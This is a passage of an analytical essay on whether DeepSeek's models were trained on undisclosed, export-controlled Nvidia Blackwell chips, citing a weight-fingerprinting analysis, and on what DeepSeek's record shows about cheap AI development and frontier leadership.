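If DeepSeek used much better hardware than it disclosed, its results would owe less to insight. The strongest evidence on this is Will DePue's November 2026 analysis, Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*.

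A model's weights start as random numbers, which a program generates from a value called a seed. When a GPU generates them, the order in which it fills them in depends on how many processor cores it has. Training changes the weights but leaves faint traces of the original numbers. DePue recovered such traces from published weights and searched about 6 trillion combinations of seeds and layouts for any that reproduce the traces.

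V3's weights match Nvidia's Hopper generation, as DeepSeek had said. V4-Flash's weights match Blackwell chips with 148 cores, and V4-Pro's match those with 152. Nvidia needs a licence to export either kind to China, and nobody has reported one. Sigma measures how far a result stands out from random variation. In a search this large, the best match by chance would reach about 8 sigma, but the strongest evidence for each of the six models from four Chinese companies that matched Blackwell ranged from 49 to 1,385 sigma. The method also gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware.

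DePue says the fingerprint identifies the kind of chip that created the starting weights, and that the same kind probably trained the model. Specially configured AMD chips could leave the same pattern, but he excluded them for V4-Flash and thinks them very unlikely for V4-Pro. He also says the analysis can't show where the chips were, how DeepSeek got access to them or whether anyone broke the law.

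Other evidence supports his view, however. The Information's *DeepSeek is Using Banned Nvidia Chips in Race to Build Next Model* described several thousand Blackwell chips, and ChinaTalk relays Liang's remark that DeepSeek could get noncompliant chips. DeepSeek did work with Huawei on V4, and Cunningham cites a Reuters report that Huawei chips were used for some of the training. He adds that this could have been a later stage than pre-training, and that DeepSeek still seems to reserve Nvidia chips for its most important runs.

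Restricted chips explain V4 better than V3. DePue's method can't distinguish an H800 from an H100, so it doesn't prove that V3 used only the chips DeepSeek named. But the two chips compute equally fast, so V3 would have taken the same number of GPU-hours on either. DePue estimates that V4-Pro took 2,000 to 2,500 Blackwell GPUs two to three months to train. At V3's speed, training it in the same time would have taken 3,600 to 5,400 H800s. The Blackwells made V4 faster to train and left more time for experiments, but DeepSeek could have trained it more slowly on hardware it already had.

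### What each claim has going for it

DeepSeek's record clearly supports the claim that a developer can match an existing capability cheaply. V3 matched Llama 3.1 405B with a tenth of the compute, R1 came close to o1 within months, and V4.1-Flash caught up with DeepSeek's own V4-Pro with less than half the FLOP. Even including experiments, V3's compute probably cost $11 million to $44 million, about as much as Claude 3.5 Sonnet's final training run alone. But these are the costs of a follower that knew its targets were achievable and had other companies' papers to build on.

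DeepSeek's record supports the claim that new efficiency methods can be found cheaply, if "cheaply" is judged by the standards of the largest companies. The four innovations behind V3 and R1 probably took a few million dollars' worth of compute, and DeepSeek has since found more. But it used thousands of GPUs, and the cost is likely to rise as its models grow. If V4-Pro's final training run used a fifth of its total development compute, the rest would be 31 million GPU-hours at V3's speed, or $63 million. That is nearly four times the single estimate of $17 million for V3's research compute, and well above the range's upper end of $38 million. It is still small next to what the leading American companies spend, but a university or a start-up with a few servers couldn't do research on that scale.

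Nothing in DeepSeek's record supports the claim that a company can lead the frontier without large clusters. DeepSeek has trailed the strongest closed models by its own account, and it has responded by buying chips and raising money. R1, its most celebrated model, reproduced an ability that OpenAI had already shown. Still, one company's history can't prove that leading with few chips is impossible, and DeepSeek may also trail because it started late on data labelling and pays its researchers less. A developer with a small cluster could make a convincing case that it is possible by introducing a major new capability and keeping American companies months behind, but DeepSeek hasn't done that yet.
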